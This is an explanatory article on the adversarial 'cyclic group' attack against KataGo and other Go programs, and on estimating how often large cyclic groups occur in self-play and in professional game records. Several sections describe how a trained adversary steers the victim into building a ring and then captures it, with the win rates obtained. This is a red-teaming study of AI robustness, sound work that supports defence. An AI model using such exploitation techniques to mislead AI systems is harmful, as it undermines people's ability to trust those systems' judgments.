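# How often large cyclic groups and other rare shapes appear in Go self-play and in human game records

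## Background: Go, self-play and the attack on cyclic groups

Go is a board game in which two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, each trying to control more of the board than the other. The strongest players today are computer programs. Two of the best known, KataGo and Leela Zero, learned by playing against themselves, without studying human games. In 2022 researchers trained another program to find positions that KataGo misjudges. It found that KataGo misjudges cyclic groups, which are groups of stones that form a closed loop. KataGo rates a large cyclic group as safe even when the opponent is about to capture it. An opponent who knows this can beat KataGo despite playing poorly otherwise.

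Loops like these seldom appear in ordinary games, which might explain the weakness. To understand this explanation, readers need to know some of the rules of Go and roughly how the programs learn.

### Stones, liberties and life

A stone is placed on an intersection of two lines, called a point, and stays there until the game ends or the opponent captures it. Two points are neighbours if a line joins them directly, so diagonal points are not neighbours. Stones of one colour on neighbouring points form a group. The liberties of a group are the empty points next to any of its stones. When the opponent occupies all of them, the whole group is captured and removed from the board (*A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers*, 2025). In mid-board, a lone stone has four liberties and a pair of neighbouring stones has six, while a long, winding group can have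 many more.

A group becomes safe by enclosing empty space. Suppose black stones enclose a single empty point. Players call such a space an eye. White normally cannot play there, because the new stone would have no liberties. But a move that captures stones is legal, because the captured stones are removed first, which gives the new stone liberties. White can therefore fill all the outside liberties, then play in the eye and capture the group. If Black has two separate eyes, White cannot capture the group this way, because whichever eye White tries to fill, the other is still a liberty. A group with two eyes, or with a sure way to make them, is alive. A false eye looks like an eye, but the stones around it do not all connect to one another. White can threaten to capture some of them, and Black then has to fill the point to save them.

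A group that can neither make two eyes nor break out is dead, even while its stones are still on the board. (Two opposing groups without eyes can also both survive in a standoff, where whoever attacks first would lose their own group.) Experienced players leave dead stones on the board and count them as lost instead of using moves to capture them. This habit matters for the attack described below.

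In some positions, the players could take turns capturing a single stone in the same place forever. The ko rule forbids immediate recapture, so a player must move elsewhere, ideally with a threat that the opponent has to answer, before recapturing. A broader rule, superko, bans any move that would recreate an earlier position of the whole board.

In a capturing race, two neighbouring groups of opposite colours both lack two eyes, neither can escape, and the one that runs out of liberties first dies. In the simplest races, players can work out the winner by counting liberties. With four each, whoever moves first wins, but with five against four, the side with five wins no matter who moves first. A player who miscounts by one liberty can lose the whole group and, if the group is big enough, the game.

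### How KataGo and Leela Zero learn

David Wu, who created KataGo, describes its training in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2020). KataGo's basic method comes from DeepMind's AlphaZero, as does that of Leela Zero, a distributed online project that ran for several years.

At the centre is a neural network that takes a board position as input and produces two main outputs. The policy output assigns a probability to each possible next move. The value output estimates the chance of winning from that position. A tree search combines the two. Starting from the current position, it follows a line of moves until it reaches a position it has not yet examined, evaluates that position with the network, adds it to the tree and starts again from the top. At each step down the tree, KataGo's search follows the move c with the highest score on this formula:

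V(c) + 1.1 × P(c) × √N / (1 + N(c))

V(c) is the average value of the positions already examined after that move, and P(c) is the policy's probability for it. N(c) is the number of times the search has gone through the move, and N is the total for all the available moves. The first term favours moves with a high average value. The second favours moves with a high policy probability, and it shrinks as the search goes through a move more often. A program's number of visits is the number of positions it examines before it moves. A program running "without search" chooses its moves directly from the policy output.

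Training then uses these games to adjust the policy towards the moves that the search favoured, and the value towards the actual results. A better network improves the search, which produces better games for further training. KataGo's original run started from random play and generated 4.2 million games in 19 days, on at most 28 graphics processors. The networks that researchers attacked in 2022 had received far more training.

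The self-play loop can correct only errors that affect its games. If the value output is wrong about some shape, the error has no effect until a game contains that shape and the result depends on it. The same network also plays both sides, so a player's mistake goes unpunished if the opponent makes the same misjudgment. Wu adds random noise to the policy at the start of the main searches, giving the noise a quarter of the weight, so that the search considers some unexpected moves. This may not be enough to bring odd shapes into the training games.

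### What counts as a large cyclic group

Most groups branch like trees, with essentially one route through the stones from one end to another. A large cyclic group has two routes because its stones form a closed ring around enemy stones, which are called the inside group.

Small rings appear in practically every game, because living groups need eyes and any eye has a ring of stones around it. A network therefore gets plenty of practice on them and handles them well. The ring around a one-point eye fits into an area three points wide and has nothing inside it, whereas a large cyclic group can spread over a quarter of the board and has an enemy group in the middle. Large cyclic groups also need room. In the experiments that uncovered the weakness, the attacking program built its rings only on boards of 12 by 12 or larger, and it won only on those boards.

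If the opponent surrounds a ring-shaped group from outside, the ring must make two eyes or capture something to live, like any other group. Capturing the group inside it would usually give it plenty of eye space, but that takes moves, and the opponent gets moves too. The ring therefore ends up in a capturing race, with enemy stones both inside and outside it.

It is slightly unclear which shapes count as cyclic groups. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) note in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* that a ring with one stone missing probably still registers as a ring in KataGo's network. Anyone counting cyclic groups has to decide how to treat these near-rings.

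### One attack from start to finish

Wang and colleagues found the attack by training a program, the adversary, to beat a frozen copy of KataGo, the victim. The adversary started from a random network and learned by playing the victim repeatedly. It could run the victim's network on any position to predict its replies, but could not see the network's weights. The first successful adversary won on a technicality, by getting KataGo to pass too early and end the game. The team blocked this with a hard-coded rule and trained again. The second round produced the cyclic attack and used about 14% as much computing as training the victim had.

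Kellin Pelrine, a member of the team and a strong amateur player (6 dan), annotated one game that shows how the attack works. The patched victim played Black with 1,600 visits a move, and the adversary played White with 600. According to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, this adversary came from a slightly earlier point in training than the version behind the headline results.

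White opened badly. By move 9 the victim's value output gave it a more than 90% chance of winning, and Pelrine thinks a human in a high-level match would also have had a large advantage. At move 20 White began to build the inside group, a small group in one quarter of the board that would normally be considered dead. Elsewhere White played mostly on the second and third lines from the edge and let Black have the centre. The team suspects that this helps White later, because KataGo often doesn't answer enemy moves in areas where it is already strong.

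At move 74 White started using the "dead" stones. Over more than a hundred moves, White gradually surrounded Black's stones in the top left, while they linked up into a ring that was cut off from the rest of Black's position.

Up to move 189, Black could have saved the ring from capture with a simple move and won by a huge margin. Pelrine thinks that even someone who had played for a few months or less might have found such a move. After move 189, Black could no longer save it. The game went on for another 109 moves, and White won by 83.5 points.

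The evaluation failed, while the search and the rest of the program worked normally. In the games that the adversary wins, the victim's value output typically gives the victim a better than 99% chance of winning for most of the game and collapses very late, often one move before the capture. *Adversarial policies in Go* describes a game with 4,096 visits in which the estimate swung repeatedly during an ending that involved a ko. The victim's estimate was 91% on move 248, under 1% on move 250, over 99% on move 254, under 1% on move 266, 99% on move 268 and under 1% on move 272. The adversary captured the ring on move 273.

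### How well it worked

The first results, all against networks that had no special training on cyclic groups, look like this:

| Opponent | Visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, patched | no search | 1,048 | 100% |
| KataGo | 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| KataGo, patched | 4,096 | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| KataGo | 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| KataGo | 10 million | 50 | 72% |
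| Leela Zero | up to 40,000 | 132 | 6.1% |
| ELF OpenGo | 80,000 | 142 | 3.5% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo with 4,096 visits is already much stronger than the best human players. More search helps the victim, but slowly. The two high-search figures each come from only 50 games, so either could be off by about ten percentage points. The team also took five positions from games that KataGo had lost at 1 million visits, each the last position from which it could still have won. When given 1 billion visits, KataGo chose a losing move in all five.

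The low figures for Leela Zero and for ELF OpenGo, Facebook's reimplementation of AlphaZero, come from eight and five wins respectively. They do not necessarily mean that those programs are mostly immune, because the adversary had never trained against either of them. Its search also kept predicting the replies KataGo would have made, so it must have mispredicted many of its opponents' moves.

The human results show fairly clearly that Leela Zero has the weakness and that the adversary was just not very good at reaching it. Pelrine studied the adversary's games and then played the attack unaided. *Human games*, a page of the same project, records a win over KataGo and another over Leela Zero, both at 100,000 visits, as well as six wins in nine games against Leela Zero at 4,096. Pelrine also won 14 games out of 15 against JBXKata005, then the strongest program available on the online server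 KGS. In the remaining game Pelrine captured the ring as planned, but the program had enough points elsewhere to win. Pelrine even beat JBXKata005 after giving it a nine-stone head start, with which a top human player would be practically certain to beat anyone. Other players have since used the attack against ELF OpenGo, Sai and FineArt, and *Adversarial policies in Go* lists Golaxy as vulnerable too.

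The attack does not take great skill at Go. Tony Wang, a novice and one of the paper's lead authors, beat the strongest cyclic adversary by 36.5 points in one game and 65.5 in another. That adversary also played over 2,300 games on KGS in a month and ended up ranked around 17 kyu, the level of a beginner. KataGo's developers have since added cyclic positions to its training, but newly trained adversaries have beaten the resulting networks too.

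Wang and colleagues call cyclic groups "normally very rare", and Gleave, McLean and colleagues (2023), in *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes*, write that the positions "rarely occur in human games", but neither gives a number. The relevant figure is the natural frequency, meaning the share of games in which the shape arises from an ordinary start, rather than a prepared position, and without either player aiming for it. The adversary's own games can't be used to estimate this, because its strategy is to get the victim to build a ring. In all ten of its defeats that the team examined, the victim had still built a ring or come within one stone of completing one.

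If large cyclic groups are rare, it may be because strong players avoid building them as bad Go, or because self-play never reaches the parts of the game where they occur. Alternatively, the programs may meet a fair number of these groups but fail to learn the general lesson from them, perhaps because their networks miscount the liberties. How rare are large cyclic groups in the programs' training games and in human games, and which of these explanations fits the evidence?

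## How often the shapes appear in self-play games

As of late 2026, no one appears to have published a count of large cyclic groups in self-play games. The best available figure is an estimate by David Wu, KataGo's developer, who thinks the dangerous kind appears in fewer than one game in a thousand. Judging that estimate requires knowing roughly how a count would work, because the result depends heavily on which shapes are included.

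### How to count rings

A computer can find rings with a fairly simple procedure. It removes one group's stones from a position and checks how the rest of the board, including both empty points and other stones, divides into separate regions. A ring leaves a region that doesn't touch the edge, whereas a wall from one side of the board to the other leaves two regions that both touch it. If the enclosed region contains enemy stones, the group is a candidate. The computer then discards candidates that are already alive for some other reason, such as having two eyes elsewhere.

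If Black encloses a 2×2 space in the middle of the board, the smallest solid ring around it is the border of a 4×4 square, which takes 16 − 4 = 12 stones. For a space a points wide and b points high, the ring takes 2a + 2b + 4 stones. White can have at most three stones inside the 2×2 space, because four would have no liberties.

A 12-stone ring with a white stone or two inside is a big eye with dead stones in it, which is common in Go. A count of cyclic groups therefore needs a minimum size for the enclosed space, and there is no standard one. A high minimum would miss some of the shapes that matter. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) trained new adversaries against hardened versions of KataGo, and one adversary favoured a very compact inside group, a diamond of four stones around an empty point. This diamond fits into a 3×3 space, which a solid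 ring of only 16 stones can enclose.

Diagonal links make rings harder to detect. The four corner stones of the 12-stone ring don't touch the enclosed space, so without them the other eight still block every way out along the lines. But those eight stones form four separate pairs that touch only diagonally, so a program that looks for solid groups would find no ring.

Players often link stones diagonally. Two diagonal black stones share two neighbouring points. If both points are empty, the link is normally safe, because when White plays on one, Black can connect on the other. If White already has a stone on one, White can cut by playing on the other. A counting program should therefore join groups only across safe links. It should also recognise the bamboo joint, in which two pairs of stones face each other across a one-point gap. One of Tseng and colleagues' adversaries gets its victim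 to build rings out of bamboo joints, and the victim then loses the whole ring by filling in a joint at the wrong moment. A count of solid rings would miss that ring until the move before its capture.

The program can also count shapes that aren't rings. If White occupies both of the shared points at a corner, the black stones there are cut apart, but the white stones inside still can't get out. Wu has edited positions in this way and reports that KataGo then judges them correctly. The misjudgment appears when the surrounding stones link back to themselves, and surrounding an enemy group isn't enough to trigger it. The program should therefore let the enclosed region extend through a cut corner, so that it doesn't count the shape as a ring.

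The edge of the board matters even more. Black can enclose the same 2×2 space with far fewer stones by using the edge as part of the barrier:

| Enclosed space | Solid barrier | Barrier with diagonal links |
|---|---|---|
| 2×2 in a corner | 5 stones | 4 stones |
| 2×2 on a side | 8 stones | 6 stones |
| 2×2 in the middle | 12 stones | 8 stones |
| 3×3 in the middle | 16 stones | 12 stones |

Players usually take territory in the corners first, so groups that wall off a corner or part of a side are very common. They aren't loops, because the stones run from one point on the edge of the board to another without closing. If they counted, nearly every game would contain a "ring", so the procedure requires that the enclosed region not touch the edge.

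A count of rings can include or exclude near-rings, which have one stone missing. The 12-stone ring has 12 such versions. Four lack a corner stone, but the stones inside still have no way out along the lines. The other eight have an open gap. Wang and colleagues think that KataGo's network probably treats near-rings much like complete rings, which is a reason to include them. Nearly every ring is a near-ring just before its last stone is played, and some near-rings never close, so including them can only raise the count, perhaps by a lot.

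The most difficult step is deciding which rings are already alive. Benson's algorithm can prove that some groups are safe no matter how many moves the opponent makes in a row, and KataGo includes its results in the network's input, as Wu describes. A program that counts rings could use the algorithm to discard the safest ones automatically, but many living groups survive only because their owner answers threats, and the algorithm can't prove those safe. The obvious way to judge the remaining rings would be to use a strong Go program, but such programs are unreliable on these shapes.

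A ring can also live with eyes that would be false in an ordinary group, because the stones on either side of each eye connect around the rest of the ring. Players call such a group a two-headed dragon. A simple eye-counting program would tend to misclassify it as in danger, so someone who plays Go well would probably have to look at the doubtful cases.

The rate per game differs from the rate per position. If a ring appears in one game in 1,000 and stays on the board for 50 of 250 moves, rings appear in 0.1% of games but only 0.02% of positions. The network trains on positions, so the second number is closer to the share of its training that involves rings. But successive positions with the same ring are nearly identical, so the network learns much less from 50 of them than it would from 50 different rings.

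KataGo's training also skips most positions. In the original run, about 4.2 million games yielded 241 million training samples, or about 57 per game. A ring present for a fifth of a typical game would appear in about 11 of its samples.

### Wu's estimate and the argument for it

Wu estimated in an online discussion of the attack in early 2023 that large cycles occur naturally in probably under 0.1% of games, counting only groups that were "not already strong or alive for other reasons". This excludes rings that were never in danger, so the frequency of all rings could be well above 0.1%. Wu also didn't define "large" or say whether he counted near-rings.

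The figure is Wu's judgment as a developer. He has probably looked at KataGo's games more closely than anyone, but his evidence for the figure comes from professional human play, where he recalls a notable case occurring only once every few years. Strong programs and professionals play somewhat differently, so this is at best indirect evidence about self-play.

In the thread *Ars Technica article about go*, a forum user named luigi quotes another version of the claim, in which Wu says that a simple method of counting liberties that fails on large loops works on "99.9%+ of the data in natural games". Wu adds that where the method could fail in theory, the group is often alive anyway by chance. "Data" may mean positions here. Each ring usually lasts for only part of a game, so if 0.1% of positions contain a ring, there could be several times as many rings as if 0.1% of games do. In both versions,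 Wu was clearly giving a rough idea of the scale, not a measurement.

Even at a rate of 0.1%, these shapes would have appeared in about 4,200 games in KataGo's original run alone. A person could learn a good deal about cyclic groups from that many games, but a neural network trained on millions of games at once might learn very little from them.

In December 2022, the KataGo project began starting some of its self-play games, "a few tenths of a percent" by Wu's account, from positions with cyclic groups already on the board. Within two months, the network's predictions had changed dramatically in many such positions and were still improving. Wu also concluded from this that the natural frequency must have been much lower than the seeded share, because otherwise the network should have learned from natural games long before.

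Sources differ somewhat on the seeded share. Tseng and colleagues say it began at 0.08% and grew to a few tenths of a percent as Go players found more kinds of cyclic position. *Adversarial policies in Go* gives it as about 0.1%.

If the lower figures are right for those first two months, Wu's argument is stronger. If the natural frequency had been 0.1%, seeding another 0.1% of games would only have doubled the number with a dangerous ring. KataGo had already trained for years without correcting the error, so it would be odd for twice as many examples to cause a sudden change. If the natural frequency had been 0.001%, the seeding would have multiplied the examples about a hundredfold, and a sudden change would be much less surprising.

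The new network design that KataGo adopted in early 2023 can't be the main cause of the improvement. In RobertJasiek's forum thread *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, Wu reports that the older, 60-block network had improved a lot on these positions.

The network probably learns much less from a natural game with a ring than from a seeded one, so the assumption that it learns equally from both is the weak point. A seeded game has the ring on the board from its first move, whereas a natural ring may form late and affect only a few training samples. Many natural rings are also alive, so the network is correct to predict that they will survive.

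Networks may also learn little from natural rings that really are in danger. Both players misjudge the ring in the same way, so the side that could capture it is unlikely to try, and its survival to the end of the game then seems to confirm the mistake. The seeded games instead started with the attack already under way, from positions that Tseng and colleagues describe as hand-written and based on the adversary's strategy. In many of them, the capture was probably close enough for ordinary self-play to find it by chance. This fits Wu's description of the early results, in which most of the improvement was in positions shortly before the final capture. He expected the learning to take several more generations of networks to spread back to earlier positions.

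To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that 1% of natural games contained a large ring with enemy stones inside, and that nine in ten of those rings were alive anyway. Dangerous rings would then appear in 0.1% of games, which is Wu's upper limit. If the opponent attacked the ring in only one in twenty of those games, the attack would occur in 0.005% of all games. Seeding 0.1% of games would then multiply the useful examples by about 20, enough to explain a sharp change even though 1% of games already contained a ring.

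The response to seeding is good evidence that KataGo rarely saw cyclic groups *under attack*. It is weaker evidence that dangerous rings were rare, and it is little evidence of how common rings were in general. Wu's estimate of under 0.1% still seems reasonable for dangerous rings, but it is not an estimate of the share of self-play games that contain a large cyclic group.

### What the training games look like

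KataGo's training games are unusually varied, yet rings appear to be rare in them. Its original run used boards from 9×9 to 19×19. According to Tseng and colleagues, recent training also includes 7×7 and 8×8 boards, and 53.6% of games are on 19×19. The shares they list add up to about 92% of games on boards of 12×12 or larger, the sizes on which the original cyclic adversary built its rings, so lack of room does not explain why rings are rare.

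KataGo also trains under different ko rules, and in some games players may make moves that capture their own stones. It varies komi, the points a player receives to make up for moving second. Komi is usually around 7.5, and changing it gives the network practice at playing from ahead and from behind. Some games give one side extra stones at the start, as in a handicap game between people of different strengths.

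Other settings make the openings less predictable. KataGo plays the first moves of some games directly from the policy output, without search, so these openings include moves that a search would have rejected. It also "forks" some games by branching off from an earlier game with a different move. These settings should produce plenty of strange openings, but a ring needs both sides to cooperate over many moves. In the game that Pelrine annotated, the ring took more than a hundred moves to form, and the adversary was steering towards it the whole time.

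The random noise in KataGo's search has a limited effect. To save computing time, KataGo makes a full search on only a quarter of its turns, initially with a limit of 600 visits and later 1,000. On the other turns it makes a quick search of 100 visits, later 200, and switches the noise off to play as well as it can. Only the full searches become training samples. In those searches, the program gives each move it tries a minimum number of visits, even if the move looks bad at first. If the move still looks bad after that, the program removes the extra visits from the training data so the network doesn't learn to imitate it. This is a good way to discover a single surprising move, but it seems much less suited to discovering a plan whose benefit appears only a hundred moves later.

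KataGo's developers manually add some starting positions that ordinary self-play seldom reaches. Tseng and colleagues report that 14% of the program's self-play games start from such positions, though this figure dates from late 2023 and may have changed since. The developers do this to improve KataGo's play in certain tricky sequences and its analysis of human games, which often reach positions that the program would avoid.

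The project relied heavily on this method in an earlier experiment. *Updates and a New Run*, from Jane Street, the trading firm where Wu worked, describes a week of special training on a famous Go problem, number 120 in the collection *Igo Hatsuyoron*, on which all modern programs had failed. About 70% of the self-play games started from positions in that problem. Otherwise the training worked much as before.

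Cyclic positions have always had a much smaller share. Even if a few tenths of a percent of games started from them, there would be only two or three such games for every hundred that start from other unusual positions. The developers have reason to keep the share small, because every seeded game replaces an ordinary one and they want KataGo to be good at the whole of Go.

Leela Zero's training was narrower. Wu notes that almost all the major programs modelled on AlphaZero could play on only one board size and under one set of rules. Leela Zero used the full 19×19 board and a komi of 7.5. All of its games therefore had room for rings, but they varied far less in other respects. At various points the project also trained on games played by ELF OpenGo's networks.

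Wu tested Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo on cyclic positions by hand in about 2020 or 2021, before the attack existed, and found that they made the same mistakes as KataGo. So the variety added to KataGo's training up to then had not been enough to fix the problem. It may have produced few additional rings, or some that the network learned nothing from.

### The archives and the sample a count would need

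Anyone can look up KataGo's training games on the project's website and use them for a count. The current training run began on 28 November 2020 and relies on volunteers who run the games on their own computers. By autumn 2026 they had uploaded 106,306,899 training games, containing about 5.4 billion training samples, and were adding around 400,000 games a week.

Since December 2022, some of these games have started with a cyclic group on the board, and those have to be excluded. Games after that date that start from an empty board are also suspect, because the network had begun to learn about cyclic groups and might build, attack or avoid them more often than before. The best sample would come from the first two years of the run.

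KataGo had collected 59,664,754 games by the spring of 2024. If they arrived at a steady pace, roughly 35 million date from before December 2022. Anyone counting the shapes would also have to remove games that began from other unusual positions, since the people who chose those positions might have included a ring unintentionally. Tseng and colleagues had no access to that set of positions when they trained their own program, but discarding games that don't begin with an empty board should remove most of the affected games. Forked games and games with an extreme komi are harder to classify. The network learns from them, but they aren't quite ordinary Go, so it would be best to report them separately.

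Games from different stages of training shouldn't be counted together either. KataGo's original run began with random play, and random moves may well produce loops much more often than good ones do. The current run started from a strong network but has used many others since. In August 2026 it began switching self-play to transformers, a different kind of network that can directly relate distant parts of the board. A count of this year's games might differ considerably from a count of games from 2021.

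Leela Zero's archive is useful because the project ended before anyone discovered the cyclic attack, so nobody had added cyclic positions to its training. But the archive is incomplete. By 2020, hosting problems had taken some of the data offline, and Wu had to fill the gaps with estimates when he compared how much computation the two programs used. Volunteers have repackaged some of the surviving games and sorted them by the network that played them, so researchers could compare early and late play.

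Researchers who study cyclic groups have generally worked from games that an adversary produced. For example, *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) tests new network designs on 24 games between the cyclic adversary and KataGo, taken from Wang and colleagues' collection. The test consisted of 720 games, 30 from each of the 24 cyclic positions. This is a reasonable test of whether a network handles rings correctly, but it can't show how often rings arise naturally, because every game has a ring by design.

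Existing pattern counts for Go cover much smaller shapes. *Move ordering and communities in complex networks describing the game of go* (2014) counts the arrangements of stones immediately around each move in a database of human games. In one version, 96,771 of the 193,995 possible patterns, about half, never occur, so it would not be surprising if some larger shapes were very rare. But the patterns are too small to show whether their stones belong to a ring.

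A useful count of rings would not need a huge sample. If the true share of games with a dangerous ring is p, the chance of finding none in n randomly chosen games is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when n × p is about 3, which is the basis of the statistical "rule of three": if there are no cases in n games, the rate is probably below 3/n, with 95% confidence.

To support Wu's figure of 0.1%, someone would have to check 3,000 games and find no dangerous rings. A limit of 0.01% would take 30,000 games, and a limit of 0.001% would take 300,000, which is less than a week of KataGo's current output. Finding one ring would raise the sample needed for the 0.1% limit to about 4,700 games, and finding two would raise it to about 6,300.

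Estimating the rate takes more games than setting an upper limit on it. If the true rate were 0.05%, a sample of 200,000 games would contain about 100 dangerous rings, enough to estimate the rate to within about 20%. Ideally the games would come from many networks, because one network's style of play may make rings unusually common or rare. Forked games that share an opening also aren't fully independent, and including too many of them would make the estimate look more precise than it is.

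An ordinary computer could search 3,000 games quickly. A 250-move game on a 19×19 board has about 90,000 points to check across all its positions, so 3,000 games have about 270 million. The program's mistakes would be a bigger concern. If it missed half of the dangerous rings, finding none in 3,000 games would show only that the rate was below 0.2%. False alarms could distort the result even more. If the program wrongly flagged one game in 1,000, it would report rings at the rate Wu gives as his upper limit, even if there were none.

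A person would therefore have to check the flagged games. With 200,000 games, a true rate of 0.05% and one false alarm per 1,000 games, there would be about 300 positions to check. A strong amateur could probably do it in a few days.

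## How often the shapes appear in human game records

Nobody appears to have counted large cyclic groups in human games either. The evidence is a remark by Wu, a general statement from the team that found the attack, and a few professional games that enthusiasts wrote up because a ring in them behaved unusually. This evidence suggests that dangerous rings appear in perhaps one professional game in 10,000, or even less often, but it all depends on somebody noticing the ring.

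### What Wu's remark implies

Wu's "every few years" refers to top professional tournaments and leagues, where a notable case usually makes the Go news. He adds "as far as I can tell", so the estimate rests on his memory of Go news, which he follows closely.

We can turn the remark into a rate using John Fairbairn's figure of around 5,000 professional games a year. Fairbairn, who compiles the GoGoD collection of game records, gives this figure in *Triple Ko in Korea*, a forum thread begun by Ferran (2024). One case every three years would then be one in 15,000 games. One every two years would be one in 10,000, and one every five years would be one in 25,000. A rate of 0.1%, Wu's upper limit for natural games, would mean about five cases a year.

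So the remark implies a rate roughly 15 times lower than the limit Wu gives in the same comment. He was probably right to leave a margin. He was talking about top-level play, and if that means only 1,000 of the 5,000 games a year, one case every three years is one in 3,000. News reports also miss cases, since people may not notice a ring that dies in an ordinary-looking fight. If only one dangerous ring in 15 were reported, the true rate would be 0.1%, which is Wu's limit.

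Gleave and colleagues give no source for their statement that the positions are rare in human games. It presumably rests on the experience of the Go players involved, especially Pelrine. As far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the weakness before, although enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo as a playing partner and analysis tool since 2019. This somewhat supports the statement, because if rings under attack were common in human games, many people reviewing their games would have seen KataGo rate a dying group as safe. Some may have seen this and thought little of it.

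### Professional games with a ring

The best list of actual cases is *False eyes and snakes*, a web page by the mathematician Andries Brouwer. It gives five professional games in which a group lived because it looped round:

| Year | Players | Event | How the group lived |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1967 | Kang Cheolmin and Yoon Kihyun | Korean youth cup final | One proper eye and three false-looking ones |
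| 1969 | Ishigure Ikuro and Shinohara Masami | Oza preliminaries | The ring kept a false-looking eye real |
| 1988 | Nakano Hironari and Hotta Seiji | Honinbo preliminaries | One proper eye and one or two false-looking ones |
| 2016 | Kim Jiseok and Choi Cheolhan | Korean league | Two eyes, at least one of them false-looking |
| 2019 | Ueno Asami and Ichiriki Ryo | Ryusei final | The second eye depended on winning a ko |

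Brouwer calls an eye locally false if the stones next to it don't all connect within the 3×3 square around it, and globally false if they don't all connect anywhere on the board. In most groups a locally false eye is also globally false, but a ring can connect the stones outside the 3×3 square, which makes the eye only locally false.

A group can live on globally false eyes if each of its separately connected parts touches at least two of them. The 1967 group lived this way. Its parts formed a circle but were not solidly connected, so a program that searched only for solid rings would have missed one of the few known cases.

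The 2016 game is the best documented. Kim, playing White, invaded Black's large framework in the lower right, and the stones survived as a two-headed dragon around a black group, though Kim lost the game. Lin (2016), reviewing the game for the European Go Federation, calls this kind of life extremely rare and expects most players never to see it in their own games.

Members of a Go forum discussed the game in *Okjib hwal(Korean term for living without 2 complete eyes)*. One had watched it with professionals and strong amateurs, and had suggested the shape at move 118, 18 moves before it appeared. Another reported that the commentator on the Korean channel Baduk TV took the position for a seki, a standoff in which the group's points would not count. This member disagreed because the ring's survival was not tied to an opposing group's. The commentator's uncertainty about how to score the shape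 suggests that it is rare.

In a mathematical discussion of eyes, Landman likewise describes living on two false eyes as "extremely rare, but not unknown, in actual play", and cites a commentary on a game of Hotta's.

All five games were played between 1950 and 2021, a period for which the largest annotated set of professional games holds about 98,500. That gives a rate of about one in 20,000, close to the figure from Wu's remark. The agreement is weak evidence, because both figures depend on people noticing an odd shape and talking about it. The list also has no games between 1988 and 2016, although professionals played tens of thousands of recorded games in those years. I expect a systematic search would find more.

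The bigger problem is that all five groups on Brouwer's list lived, while the attack on KataGo involves captured rings. People write up a ring that lives on false eyes because it is unusual. A ring with two ordinary eyes interests no one, and a captured ring may look like any other large group that died.

### The collections and what they should contain

Several collections of game records are big enough for a proper count of rare shapes. GoGoD, short for Games of Go on Disk, began when T Mark Hall typed up the games of the nineteenth-century master Shusaku. Its first full database, sold in 2001, had around 11,700 games, and Fairbairn counted 126,000 in 2024. Go4Go's *Go Games* lists 126,084 professional games in its collection as of March 2026. Go4Go's maintainer, a strong amateur, checks the moves by hand and with software. The two collections must overlap heavily.

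*The ProfessionAl Go annotation datasEt (PAGE)* (Gao, Zhang and Li, 2022) contains 98,525 games from Go4Go, with every move analysed by KataGo. *Very simple statistical evidence that AlphaGo has exceeded human limits* (Kwon, 2020) uses 73,522 professional games from 1940 to early 2017 and much larger sets from two online servers, Tygem in Korea and TOM in China. *Joe's Go Database* combines professional and top amateur games from many sources, with most of the information about each game removed. *Mixing Expert Knowledge* (2026), a project to train language models on Go, uses the largest set, with over 5 million records of games by professionals and top amateurs.

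The number of rings each should contain is simple to work out:

| Collection | Games | Cases at 1 in 1,000 | Cases at 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TOM | 50,956 | 51 | 5 |
| Kwon's professional games | 73,522 | 74 | 7 |
| PAGE | 98,525 | 99 | 10 |
| GoGoD | 126,000 | 126 | 13 |
| *Joe's Go Database* | 535,721 | 536 | 54 |
| Tygem | 1,516,031 | 1,516 | 152 |
| *Mixing Expert Knowledge* | 5 million | 5,000 | 500 |

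Even Kwon's professional games would be enough to distinguish a rate of one in 1,000 from one in 10,000. Allowing for chance, the first should produce about 57 to 91 cases and the second about 3 to 13. The table also makes it hard to believe that dangerous rings occur in 0.1% of professional games, because PAGE would then hold about 99 of them and enthusiasts would have overlooked nearly all.

PAGE may offer a quicker way to find the captured rings. It ran KataGo with 100 simulations per move and repeated the analysis with 1,000 wherever the estimate jumped. PAGE came out in November 2022, a month before KataGo's developers added cyclic positions to its training, so the version it used would have rated a dying ring as safe. If a professional resigned because a ring was lost, the data should show a resignation by a player KataGo rated as far ahead. Such games should be rare enough to check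 by hand. This method would miss rings whose loss didn't decide the game.

### How the collections mislead

Professionals rarely play a lost game to the end. Asia Economy's *Is Counting Rare in Professional Go?* covers 328 Korean professional games from the first half of April 2024. Only 57, about 17%, reached the counting of the score. In the last rounds of the 2023 Samsung Cup, one of the biggest international tournaments, one game in 17 was counted.

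Resignation hides more captures than rings. A player who sees that a ring is lost will resign before the opponent captures it, but the ring is still there in the final position. Searching for captures of large rings would therefore badly undercount the rings, while searching for the rings themselves would miss only those that hadn't closed when the game ended.

Resignation also prevents some rings from forming. In the game Pelrine annotated, the adversary was already losing badly when it began the attack. A professional in that position would probably have resigned long before the ring closed. The low rate in professional records is accurate in such cases, but it partly reflects the custom of resigning lost games.

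The choice of games matters too. Fairbairn says he tends to collect interesting games over boring ones. Triple ko gives some idea of how much difference this makes. In a triple ko, three kos are open at once and the players can go on recapturing forever. Under Japanese rules, such a game normally ends without a result.

Fairbairn found 47 triple kos in GoGoD's 126,000 games, or one in about 2,680. Of these, 37 ended as void. On another page, *Quadruple Ko*, Brouwer quotes a separate count by the Nihon Ki-in, Japan's main professional organisation. By April 2015, its official tournaments had produced 24 games with no result, or one in 8,261, and ten of those were triple kos. That is about one void triple ko in 20,000 games, compared with one in 3,400 in GoGoD.

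GoGoD's rate is about six times higher. I doubt that Fairbairn's taste explains all of this, because GoGoD also covers China, Korea and earlier centuries. But for a rare and striking event, the rate in a collection like GoGoD could easily be several times too high. PAGE leans toward undercounting, because it excludes handicap games, amateur games and games that ended abnormally, some of which may have contained very strange positions.

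Triple kos are also easier to find than rings, since the referee has to be told when a game can't finish. Brouwer's list of *Void games because of a multiple ko or eternal life* has about 65 entries, compared with five on the list of rings. Ordinary kos are much more common, and a forum user called ez4u found their shapes in about two-thirds of the games in GoGoD. That search worked because a ko has a fixed local shape, but the same kind of search can't find rings because they can have almost any outline.

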